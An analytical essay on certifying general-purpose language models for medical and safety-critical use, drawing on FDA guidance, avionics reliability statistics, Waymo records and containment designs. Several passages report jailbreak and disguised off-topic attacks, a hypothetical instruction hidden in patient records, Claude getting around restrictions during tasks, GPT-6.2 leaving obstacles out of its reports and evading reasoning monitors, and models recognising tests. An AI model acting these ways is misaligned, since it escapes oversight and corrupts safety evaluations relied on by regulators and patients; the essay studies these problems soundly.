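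The same test result can also be acceptable in one use and not in another. If a hospital stopped having radiologists check the scans that the bleeding detector didn't flag, the consequences of a miss would be much worse, even with the same network. The FDA's decision therefore applies to the network in its stated use, and a manufacturer would need new evidence to sell it as a replacement for the radiologist.

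## What does generality add to the problem?

Unlike the bleeding detector, a general-purpose model starts without a single task, a fixed type of output or a reference answer for each test case. The argument that authorities can't certify it as they certify narrow networks has five premises:

1. It has no single intended function.
2. Nobody can describe the range of inputs it will receive.
3. Many of its outputs have no single correct answer to test against.
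4. Its output varies from one run to the next.
5. Another company controls its training data and its updates.

Most of these points appear in the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its outside advisers. An FDA discussion paper from August 2026 raised several of them again, according to the trade site MedTech Dive. The points aren't equally strong, and some have little to do with generality.

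### Can a product hold the model to one function?

One reply to the first premise is that a hospital buys a product, which can have one function even if the model inside it doesn't. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) tests this reply on an imagined tool. A family doctor uploads a patient's records and chest X-ray, then types a request. The manufacturer intends the tool to support referrals for suspected lung cancer in patients aged 40 to 85. One doctor asks it to report on possible cancer. Another asks it to rule out a lung abscess, and it answers that too. The second doctor is now using the tool as a device for lung disease in general, a use nobody has assessed.

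So the reply works only if the manufacturer can hold the model to its function. The cheapest way is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, such as one for human resources and one for booking medical appointments. They then asked each assistant thousands of off-topic questions, first plainly and then rewritten to look like part of its job. These are some of their results in English:

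| Model | On-topic requests accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The best models of 2025 did well, and newer ones may do better, but the figures depend on how hard someone tries to disguise a question. Lei and colleagues also got GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model to answer an off-topic coding question by disguising it further. One failure could also lead to more. As a human resources assistant, Llama-3.3 normally refused 69% of disguised questions, but it refused only 3% after it had answered one.

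Adding a reminder of the system prompt after every question raised Llama-3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions from 4% to 85%. The same reminder made a smaller Gemini model refuse over 40% of legitimate requests.

A good answer can also fall outside the approved function. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, told two models not to give specific directives, especially in emergencies, because that would make them medical devices. They then described emergencies such as a stroke and an opioid overdose. GPT-4 gave device-like advice every time and Llama-3 52% of the time, and all of the advice was clinically appropriate.

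Fine-tuning, which means further training on selected examples, changes a model's weights but doesn't necessarily narrow its scope. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to perform six kinds of language task and refuse mathematics and programming. It refused 95% of requests on those two subjects, but only 28% of other off-topic requests. With a system prompt alone, the model refused 42% of those other requests. A separate classifier that used the model's internal activity blocked the most, 91%, but it also blocked 19% of legitimate requests.

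Fine-tuning a model for a specialist field can weaken its existing safeguards. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on medical instructions. Before this training, 18% of one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) produced harmful answers, compared with 60% afterwards.

Sasaki and colleagues then tried to remove everything except medicine. They had the model generate text of all kinds and trained it to treat every possible next word in that text as equally likely, while also training it normally on medical examples. Outside medicine, the model's predictions became noise, which software could detect and replace with a refusal. Across four small models, harmful answers fell to 1% or less on every test, and medical scores stayed close to the originals. This is much closer to what a certifier wants,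 because the developer specifies what to keep instead of listing everything to remove.

A low failure rate doesn't prove that a model has lost a capability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes a stricter test, in which restoring a removed capability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. Many removal methods probably fail this test. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found that a model can behave as if it had never learned a skill but retain it in a form that an attacker can recover. A new model trained on that model's outputs did not have the hidden skill.

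Deleting parts of the network is less reliable. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, removed as many neurons as they could from small networks while preserving one skill. A little retraining often partly restored a skill they had meant to remove, because it shared neurons with the skill they kept.

Restricting the output is the surest method. Ordinary code around the lung-cancer tool could accept only "urgent referral", "routine referral" or "no referral". The product then can't diagnose an abscess or write a poem, even if the model can, and a reviewer can trace that code to a requirement. But the restriction doesn't control why the model picks one of the three. If a sentence in the patient's records read like an instruction to choose "routine", the model might follow it.

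This method is harder to apply to agents, models that carry out tasks using websites and other software. An agent's outputs are actions, and it needs many of them to be useful. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, but they illustrate a gap in the reply about products, because giving an agent one task doesn't specify what it may do to complete it.

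### Runways have coordinates and questions don't

The company with the runway network can list what varies between images, such as distance and the angle of the sun, even if it can't photograph every combination. Nobody has a comparable list for questions in ordinary language.

Suppose a woman takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and her grandson wants to know whether she can also take ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding. He might name both drugs. He might write, "My nan is on blood thinners and her knee is killing her. Is Nurofen OK?" Or he might mention only the knee and the Nurofen, and then a good answer has to start by asking what else she takes.

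*Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) varied only the instructions around multiple-choice medical questions. Some versions told the model that other doctors had ruled out the correct answer. The researchers changed how confident the wording was, how experienced the doctors were and whether the model was an "expert" or an "assistant". Two settings for each of these factors give eight versions, even without rewording the question.

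The difficulty is inferring from tested inputs how a model will handle untested ones, more than the number of possible inputs. There are also more possible photographs of a runway than anyone could test, but they can be ordered by distance, so good results at one and three kilometres are some evidence about results at two. Two wordings of a question have no agreed distance between them, and one extra word, such as "not", can reverse the right answer.

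The contrast isn't absolute. No list of conditions for the runway network will include everything that could appear in front of a camera, and a company can test its model on a sample of real questions from patients. The sample shows how the model performs on questions like those asked during the study. But the company still can't specify exactly which questions the results cover, so the product has no simple way to recognise one they don't cover, whereas the runway system could switch itself off when visibility falls below five kilometres.

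A manufacturer can make the domain describable again by replacing the text box with a form with fields for age, symptoms, smoking history and current drugs, but a much simpler program may then do the job equally well.

### When several answers are right

Testers can't count right and wrong summaries of a medical consultation the way they count the bleeding detector's results, because two good doctors would summarise the same consultation differently. The FDA gives the example of a tool that is meant to summarise a conversation between a clinician and a patient but adds a diagnosis that neither of them raised. Anyone who compares the summary with the conversation can see the mistake, but a computer can't check for it by comparing the summary with a single correct one, because none exists.

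Researchers often use exam questions instead, which have marked answers. Onitiu and colleagues object that practising medicine differs from answering exam questions, and that high scores may mislead when patients don't fit textbook cases. Another method is to have one model mark another. Sasaki and colleagues used GPT-5 to mark answers to 1,000 real patient queries, with a maximum score of five. The small Llama model's average accuracy score rose from 2.99 to 3.35 after their training. This is a reasonable way to compare two versions of a model, but a safety engineer can't convert 3.35 into a rate of dangerous answers. In certification terms, GPT-5 is also a verification tool, so it needs evidence of its own reliability.

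A requirement doesn't have to determine the whole answer, so the premise is weaker than it looks. "Every drug in the summary must appear in the conversation" is a clear requirement that many different summaries can meet, and a program can check it fairly well. The manufacturer could write similar requirements for doses, allergies and dates, but it's hard to know whether the list is complete. A summary could meet every requirement and still leave out the patient's chest pain. The requirements for the thrust reverser could also be incomplete, but engineers had only three inputs and one output to consider.

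Because the lung-cancer tool is permitted only three outputs, testers can count how often it is right by comparing each recommendation with the patient's eventual diagnosis, as they would for a narrow network.

### The same question, five times

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chatbots usually pick partly at random, which is called sampling. If the lung-cancer tool gives "urgent" a probability of 90% and "routine" 10%, and samples in those proportions, it will answer "routine" about one time in ten for the same records.

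Weissman and colleagues ran every request five times for this reason. When they asked Llama-3 a question about preventive care in family medicine, it began to give prohibited advice in one run out of five. For a question in psychiatry, it did so in three out of five. (Each time, an apology quickly replaced the text.)

With sampling switched off, the model always picks the most probable word. This fixed decoding removes the deliberate randomness, but rounding may still make outputs differ on a shared server. Servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change how the processor divides up its sums. The resulting differences are tiny and usually harmless. But if two words are almost tied, they can change which word the model picks and therefore the rest of the answer, so the answer a patient reads can depend on how busy the server was.

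Engineers can prevent this too, by keeping the order of the sums the same however many requests arrive together, though this usually slows the system down. A manufacturer that keeps the weights, software and hardware fixed can get the same output from the same input every time. Variation between runs is therefore not a good reason to refuse certification to general-purpose models as a class, though it may justify refusing a particular product whose maker hasn't removed it.

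Reproducibility is useful for certification because investigators could replay what the model did before an accident, as the French rail authority wants, and a test that passed once would pass again. But a reproducible model can still be wrong every time, for example by always picking "routine" for a patient with cancer. It can also answer differently when a question is reworded. A test of the thrust reverser covers every later flight on which the same three inputs recur, whereas the exact text of a patient's question may never recur. And if the model searches the web, its input includes whatever the websites contain that day.

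### Somebody else's model

Most companies that build a medical product on a large language model will not have trained the model. The FDA warns that they may be unable to find out much about its design or training data. The agency's older guidance on off-the-shelf software already says that a manufacturer using such software "generally gives up software life cycle control" but remains responsible for the device. As of November 2024, the FDA had never authorised an AI device that keeps learning in use. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that European and British rules also expect manufacturers to assess and validate updates before making them. If a supplier updates its model before manufacturers have done this, every product built on it could fall out of compliance.

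The usual remedy is version pinning, where the manufacturer requests a specific dated version of the model instead of the newest one. This prevents most unexpected changes, but suppliers eventually retire old versions, and hospitals may keep a device for ten years. The manufacturer also can't inspect the weights on the supplier's server to confirm that they haven't changed. It could send the same set of questions every day and compare the answers. If the supplier also offered reproducible inference, any difference would be evidence that something had changed.

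Open weights solve the update problem. The manufacturer can download the model, record a digital fingerprint of the file and run it on its own computers indefinitely, so the model stays as fixed as any runway network.

Training data are harder to assess, because developers often release a model's weights without the data. Learning assurance requires test cases that weren't used in training, and a company can't show that a published set of exam questions qualifies if it doesn't know what the model was trained on. It can instead test on patients seen after the developer released the weights. Their cases can't have been in the training data, so the test is fair, but it doesn't show what else the model learned.

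A contract could fill some of the remaining gaps by requiring the supplier to keep a version of the model available for the life of the device, give notice of changes and open its records to an auditor. A small medical company may struggle to get such terms from a large AI developer, but that obstacle is commercial. The deeper limit is that a contract can't provide information the supplier doesn't have. According to the FDA, training datasets are often so large that model developers can't know everything in them. Changing suppliers wouldn't help, because the problem comes from training on broad data.

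### Why not just train a narrow network?

Engineering can remove the variation between runs, and engineering plus a good contract can deal with the updates. Neither problem is unique to general-purpose models. A bleeding detector sold as an online service could also change overnight.

The model is general because its function, inputs and answers are open-ended. A manufacturer can remove that openness from one product by replacing the text box with a form and permitting only a short list of outputs, but each restriction makes the product less general. If the lung-cancer tool has all these restrictions, testers can treat it much like the bleeding detector. But the tool would still lack low-level requirements, as any trained network does, and its training data would still be largely unknown.

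There may still be a good reason to start from a general model, because broad training can make a narrow skill learnable. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks to say whether the number of ones among 16 particular digits was odd or even. None of the 40 networks trained on that puzzle alone learned it, even after two billion examples. When the training also included four easier puzzles, each using four of the 16 digits, 27 out of 40 networks learned the full puzzle.

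Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad corpus of text. Reading a doctor's free-text notes seems more likely to require such training, because it depends on a general command of language. For tasks like that, a manufacturer may not be able to avoid the surplus skills by training a small network from scratch. It would then have to remove them afterwards or build a system that is safe despite them.

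## Could testing alone replace a specification?

A manufacturer that can't trace its model's behaviour to a specification might offer test results instead. If the lung-cancer tool handled enough patients without a dangerous recommendation, perhaps nobody would need to know how it reached its answers. Whether that works depends on how many patients the test would need and whether the test resembles real use.

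### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose the tool fails on a proportion p of the cases it will meet in service, and testers draw cases at random from the same population. The chance of a correct answer is 1 − p for one case and (1 − p)ⁿ for n independent cases. For small p, the second figure is close to e^(−np). The testers choose n so that a system with a failure rate of p would get through without a failure only 5% of the time:

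e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3, and n ≈ 3/p

In such a test, "95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit.

| Claimed limit on failures | Failure-free testing needed | Time on one machine |
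|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 cases | About 30,000 cases | Depends on the time per case |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | About 300,000 hours | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | About 30 million hours | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | About 3 billion hours | 342,000 years |

A medical company could complete the testing in the first row. The last row is the target for catastrophic failures on an airliner, and testing to that target would take 342 years even with a thousand machines running continuously.

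One failure during the test raises the number of cases required from 3/p to about 4.7/p, because the testers need enough cases that a bad system would rarely fail only once. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, that means about 47,400 cases instead of 30,000. Two failures raise it to 6.3/p. The testers have to decide in advance how many failures to allow. If they plan for 30,000 cases and extend the test only after seeing a failure, a system right at the limit gets two chances to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

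A good tool can easily fail such a test too. A tool that fails on average once in 30,000 cases is three times better than the limit, yet it has only a 37% chance of finishing 30,000 cases without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would need to be nearly 60 times better than the limit.

### Two papers from 1993

In 1993, two pairs of researchers argued that even ingenious testing would not be sufficient for the most critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Waiting for its first failure would take about 1.14 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. They then examined ways to shorten the testing.

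Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement doesn't shorten testing enough to make it practical. In an earlier experiment with six programs, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

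Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and each fix achieves less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new and possibly worse fault, and they saw no way to rule that out except another long run without failures.

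Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. But Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence the rate could be as high as 10⁻² per hour. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing can't establish independence for very reliable software, because joint failures may be common enough to invalidate the safety case but too rare to appear in a century of tests. It is also uncertain whether the two networks that read airport signs fail independently.

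Systems that people use only occasionally are easier to test. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's 1.14 million years falls to about 16 months. A medical tool is closer to this case than to a flight-control computer, which needs ten or more inputs a second. A company could run 30,000 old patient records through the lung-cancer tool overnight. Establishing the correct answer for each patient would be the slow part, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking answers often takes much longer than producing them.

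Littlewood and Strigini also calculate that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. An assessor who wants a median time to failure of a billion hours but can test for only 1,000 must therefore base nearly all of the claim on what they believed before the test.

They suggest designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time didn't let anyone assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, so any further reduction in risk had to come from separate protection. By the 3/p rule, testers could demonstrate that figure with about 30,000 demands. Daniels and Tudor point out that even IEC 61508, which recommends statistical testing, acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is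 difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Adding what assessors already know

Later researchers kept the arithmetic but tried to make better use of prior evidence. A Bayesian assessor starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and updates those probabilities after the test. But nobody can justify such a detailed starting opinion. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), an assessor can more plausibly defend a single statement, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than 10⁻³". In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor considers every starting opinion consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

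Suppose an assessor wants to be 95% sure that the lung-cancer tool fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. Before the test, she is 80% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000. In the worst case consistent with that belief, there is an 80% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 and a 20% chance that it is just above 1 in 10,000, where a bad tool is most likely to pass the test. The odds that the tool meets her target then start at 4 to 1. A run of n successes multiplies these odds by e^(0.00009n), so they reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after about 17,300 cases without a failure.

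The table repeats this calculation for other levels of prior confidence. The last column uses a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour and prior confidence in 10⁻¹⁰.

| Prior confidence in a rate ten times better than the limit | Cases needed for 1 in 10,000 | Years on one machine for 10⁻⁹ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 | 373,000 |
| 80% | 17,300 | 198,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 | 95,000 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

Prior evidence can therefore save a medical company a lot of work. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that high prior confidence could make testing self-driving cars feasible. But prior confidence doesn't make the airliner target feasible to test unless the assessor is already convinced.

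The prior confidence also needs a basis. For avionics software, that could be the requirements, reviews and traceability of DO-178C, which, according to Rushby, make the software more likely to be perfect. A company that offers tests instead of a specification gives up this basis. It could cite its record, but Littlewood and Strigini calculate that ten successes in ten projects justify only 92% confidence in the eleventh, a figure that assumes the projects are alike and someone has verified each success. Prior confidence that a large trained model is perfect isn't plausible either. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules out perfection for self-driving software because that software relies on imperfect machine learning.

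Field records can mislead even a cautious assessor if they leave out details. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, imagine a monitor that decides whether a car should brake. In 50,000 decisions, it brakes needlessly twice and fails to brake twice. If the log records only the total of four failures, the assessor doesn't know how many were of the dangerous kind. Salako and Muhammad show that even conservative assumptions about the missing detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Even a full log may not show whether braking was necessary, because braking changes what happens next.

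### A statistical certificate for a black box

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying AI systems from their outputs alone. A public authority chooses an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a range of input variations, ε, within which the system must behave consistently. The developer then uses two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. The system passes if that limit is no higher than δ.

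To test a network that detects pedestrians, RoMA makes many randomly altered copies of one photograph, for example by adding noise or glare. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), or can be made to with a standard transformation, RoMA can calculate how often the network would choose a wrong answer.

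To see why RoMA needs so few tests, suppose that 1,000 copies have an average score of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the model answers wrongly when a score exceeds 0.50. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average. In a normal distribution, only about one value in a billion is that far above the average, so RoMA would estimate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. With the same 1,000 tests, the 3/p rule would support a failure rate of only 3 in 1,000.

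The extra precision comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. If one copy in 100,000 hits a peculiar weakness in the network, a sample of 1,000 will miss it 99% of the time. The scores will still look normal, but the true failure rate will be 10,000 times the estimate. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the method can miss such narrow weaknesses and certify an unsafe system.

gRoMA repeats the calculation for a random sample of photographs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that works for any distribution of values between 0 and 1. At 99% confidence it is √(ln 100 / 2n) for n photographs. A million photographs give a margin of about 0.0015, so the developer couldn't certify anything better than about 1 failure in 660. Levy and Perl use 10⁻⁹ as their example of a target, and a margin that small would take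 about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ photographs. This is far worse than the 3/p rule. They do say that the inequality is notoriously conservative.

gRoMA also uses only photographs that the network classifies correctly before anyone alters them. The score measures whether correct answers survive small disturbances, so a network that misses one pedestrian in 20 outright could still do well.

The main example is an emergency braking system allowed 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a limit divided among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise according to how often each occurs. Levy and Perl present it as a proof of concept and report no measurements from a real braking system. Their numerical evidence comes from earlier work on RoMA, which produced estimates within 1% of exact calculations for small collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, in under 16 minutes instead of hours. An error of 1% is small enough for measuring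 a failure rate of 5%, but it is ten million times larger than the braking system's limit of 10⁻⁹.

The earlier work tested language models by changing single characters to imitate typing errors. RoMA estimated that the models' answers would survive 94.44% and 93.94% of the changes in two tests, and the true figures were 94.61% and 93.84%. But the scores often failed the test for normality, which removes the formal guarantee. Levy and Perl suggest replacing words with others of similar meaning instead, since the scores then usually pass. The certificate would then cover synonyms but not the typing errors that real patients make.

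Their proposal to publicly set an acceptable failure rate before anyone tests the system doesn't depend on RoMA. A regulator could adopt it with the 3/p rule instead, which requires no assumption about the shape of a curve.

### Where general-purpose models break the assumptions

A popular chatbot can accumulate enough hours of use, since 100 million people using it for 30 hours each would give three billion hours. But the 3/p rule applies only if someone recognises every failure, and if the test cases are independent and drawn from the same population as future use. Nobody checks most of a chatbot's answers, and its uses range from love letters to tax returns.

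Littlewood and Strigini point out that the reliability of software always means its reliability in a particular environment. Suppose a medical chatbot always gives a dangerous answer about combining warfarin with one new drug. If the company collects its test cases at clinics where 1 in 100,000 questions is about this combination, a sample of 30,000 will probably not include one, and the company can claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. At a heart clinic where 1 in 100 questions is about it, the failure rate is 1%, a hundred times the claimed limit.

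A test can also have far fewer independent cases than it appears to. A company might write 300 questions and have a program reword each one 100 times. If the model always gets either every version of a question right or every version wrong, the company has 300 independent cases rather than 30,000, and a flawless result supports a failure-rate limit no lower than 1%. Using another language model to catch the errors has the same problem as voting programs, because two models that learned from much of the same text may share mistakes.

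Hostile users cause a different problem because they don't pick their inputs at random. A jailbreak may be too unusual to appear in a billion ordinary prompts, but someone who finds it can use it every time and post it online, so random testing can't set an upper limit on this risk. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks from their certificate, which is reasonable for a sensor sealed inside a car but leaves out much of what can go wrong with a public chatbot.

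New versions make old test evidence less useful. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on that model, on 3 September and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) 75 days later. One copy of GPT-6 Astra running continuously between those dates would have logged 1,800 hours, but showing that a system meets a limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour takes 300,000. About 170 copies running in parallel would log enough hours, but their record would apply to the old version.

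Salako and Muhammad describe recent methods for carrying evidence over to a changed system, some of which require the assessor to assume that the change was an improvement. That assumption would be hard to justify here. Some of the card's main findings, as listed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), are steps backwards. The new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse, OpenAI changed which high-risk requests they refuse. Version pinning can postpone such changes.

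### When the model recognises the test

All of these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in service. But general-purpose models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized this. In 2026, according to the news site Forkast, the evaluation group Apollo Research found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model was reasoning at length. Mowshowitz reports that, according to OpenAI's card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra.

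A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. If its behaviour does change, how far this distorts the results depends on how often and when it recognises tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 real tasks but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises a random 41% of tests. Testers will measure a rate of 0.59 in 1,000, which is too low but easy to correct. If it recognises 99.9% of tests, they will measure 1 in a million. The model is also probably more likely to recognise tests for rare and dangerous behaviour, because these often need contrived situations, which are easier to spot.

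Testers may not be able to measure a model's awareness of being tested by reading its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that GPT-6 Astra was already recognising tests without saying so in its reasoning, and OpenAI found that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

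This problem is easier to handle in a narrower product. Testers can give the lung-cancer tool old records in exactly the form it would receive in a clinic, so the model has few clues that it is being tested. It is much harder to build a convincing copy of the open internet for an agent. The GPT-6 Astra card describes an intermediate approach, in which OpenAI simulated internal use of its coding agent, Codex, to forecast misbehaviour.

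### Waymo's 270 million miles

The strongest case for field evidence comes from Waymo, whose driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities. Waymo compared more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with comparable human driving, and found that its cars had been in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries, Fortune reported in November 2026. This is the company's own analysis, but injury crashes are frequent enough over that distance that a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

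Rarer events are harder to measure. Even if some kind of accident had never happened in 270 million miles, the 3/p rule would support an upper limit of only one such accident per 90 million miles. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, the record covers 13.5 million hours, which would support a limit of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour. So even with no failures, one of the largest records of any autonomous system would fall short of the airliner target by a factor of about 200. The record is good evidence for Waymo because the comparison is with human drivers, who crash far more often than airliners do.

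The total is also weak evidence of safety on any one kind of road. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. It said that no collisions or injuries resulted from the incidents, so a count of injury crashes wouldn't have revealed the problem.

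The cars kept running on city streets, and the main benefit of a bounded driving domain is that it allows this kind of partial restriction. Waymo chooses the cities, roads and weather in which its cars operate, so each part of the domain can build up its own record, measured in miles. Crashes are also easier to notice than bad answers from a chatbot. Salako and Muhammad describe a formal version of this approach by Bishop and colleagues, in which a developer starts with a small deployment and expands it as safe operation accumulates. If the evidence for one part is inadequate, a regulator can close that part and leave the rest open. California could do this because a car's location shows whether it is on a freeway. To bar a chatbot from questions about drug interactions, a regulator would first need a reliable way to recognise them, including questions that don't mention an interaction, such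 as one about taking Nurofen for a sore knee.

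## Can a certified system contain a general-purpose model?

A manufacturer that can't specify a model's behaviour or test it enough can still design the product so that less depends on the model. In this approach, called containment, the manufacturer gives the hazardous decision to bounded software that engineers can certify in the usual way, separates the model from that software, and checks whatever passes between them. The certifier can then concentrate on the bounded software, the separation and the checks.

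### Separation, and what gets through it

Programs on an aircraft often share one processor, and partitioning keeps them apart. The operating system gives each program its own memory and a fixed share of the processor's time, so a program that crashes or runs too long can't overwrite the thrust reverser's data or delay its next calculation. Under DO-178C, programs that share a processor can have different integrity levels only if they are partitioned; otherwise they all need the level of the most critical one. The partitioning software itself needs at least that level, because every program relies on it.

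A large language model usually runs on its own hardware or on a remote server, so keeping it out of the reverser's memory is fairly easy. But partitioning doesn't stop a wrong message that arrives in the right format through a permitted channel.

The channel can also be a person. Suppose an airline gives its pilots a language model that answers questions about the aircraft manual. A low integrity level would be wrong for this model, even though it has no connection to any flight control. If a pilot asks how much runway the aircraft needs in wet conditions and the answer is 300 metres too short, the aircraft could run off the end, which could be catastrophic.

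The designers could justify a low assurance level by using the model only to find the right page of the approved manual, and having an ordinary program calculate the distance from values the pilot enters. The model could still bring up the dry-runway page when the runway isn't dry, so the page needs a clear heading and the pilot needs to read it. Even at level D, the page-finding function would need written requirements and tests.

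### A monitor with something to fall back on

Containment is harder when the model has to control something. The classic solution is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. An advanced controller, which nobody has fully verified, normally runs the machine, while a simpler, verified controller stands by. A runtime monitor checks the machine's state many times a second and switches to the simple controller before the advanced one can cause an accident.

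The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Suppose a language model steers a drone that must not cross a fence, and the backup controller can only brake. The monitor has to switch while the backup can still stop the drone in time, and the last point where that is possible depends on the drone's speed. At 10 metres per second, with brakes that slow the drone by 5 metres per second every second, the drone needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If the switch takes half a second, the drone covers another 5 metres first, so the monitor has to act at least 15 metres from the fence. At 20 metres per second, that distance rises to 50 metres.

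The monitor needs only the drone's position and speed and a reliable figure for its braking, whatever the reason the model flew the drone towards the fence. Engineers can write requirements for all three and trace those requirements to code.

ASTM F3269, first published in 2017 for drones, applies the same idea to aircraft with functions too complex to verify conventionally. It surrounds the complex function with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. DO-178C also lets a monitor reduce the level of the function it watches. The monitor takes on the level that the hazard requires, and designers must show that it detects the relevant failures and that no single fault can disable both the monitor and the function. The runway sign classifier's monitor compared two networks' answers, but the classifier had no second way of reading a sign.

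### An insulin calculator that holds a conversation

UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, is the closest thing to a certified example. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route on 23 December 2025 (K253281). A clinician enters a treatment plan that specifies the insulin type, starting and maximum doses, target blood glucose range and rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing, chatting or speaking, and the app replies with the next dose.

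According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, UpDoc's cloud software consists of a Conversation Service, also called the UpDoc Agent, and a Clinical Service. UpDoc calculates insulin instructions from the clinician's parameters. The FDA found it substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator whose users enter their data by keypad.

Most of the evidence is what any dosing software would need. The file cites IEC 62304 and describes requirements and design specifications that trace the intended use to the software's functions. It also covers risk analysis, cybersecurity, and studies in which patients and clinicians tried the critical tasks. The entry for clinical studies is "Not applicable," and the company's summary, which the FDA (2025) released with the clearance letter, confirms that nobody did clinical testing for the submission.

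The clearance includes a change control plan for new insulins, languages and ways of entering data. Every change must "maintain deterministic insulin dosing logic". Each changed version must also pass all its automated tests, and imported readings must match manually entered ones exactly.

Neither document mentions a language model or any other artificial intelligence. The claim that the software uses language models comes from the company, UpDoc (2026), which in June 2026 announced FDA clearance for the first medical software "that uses patient-facing large language models". The announcement also describes a platform that arranges follow-up tests and writes in the patient's record, which goes well beyond the insulin instructions in the December clearance.

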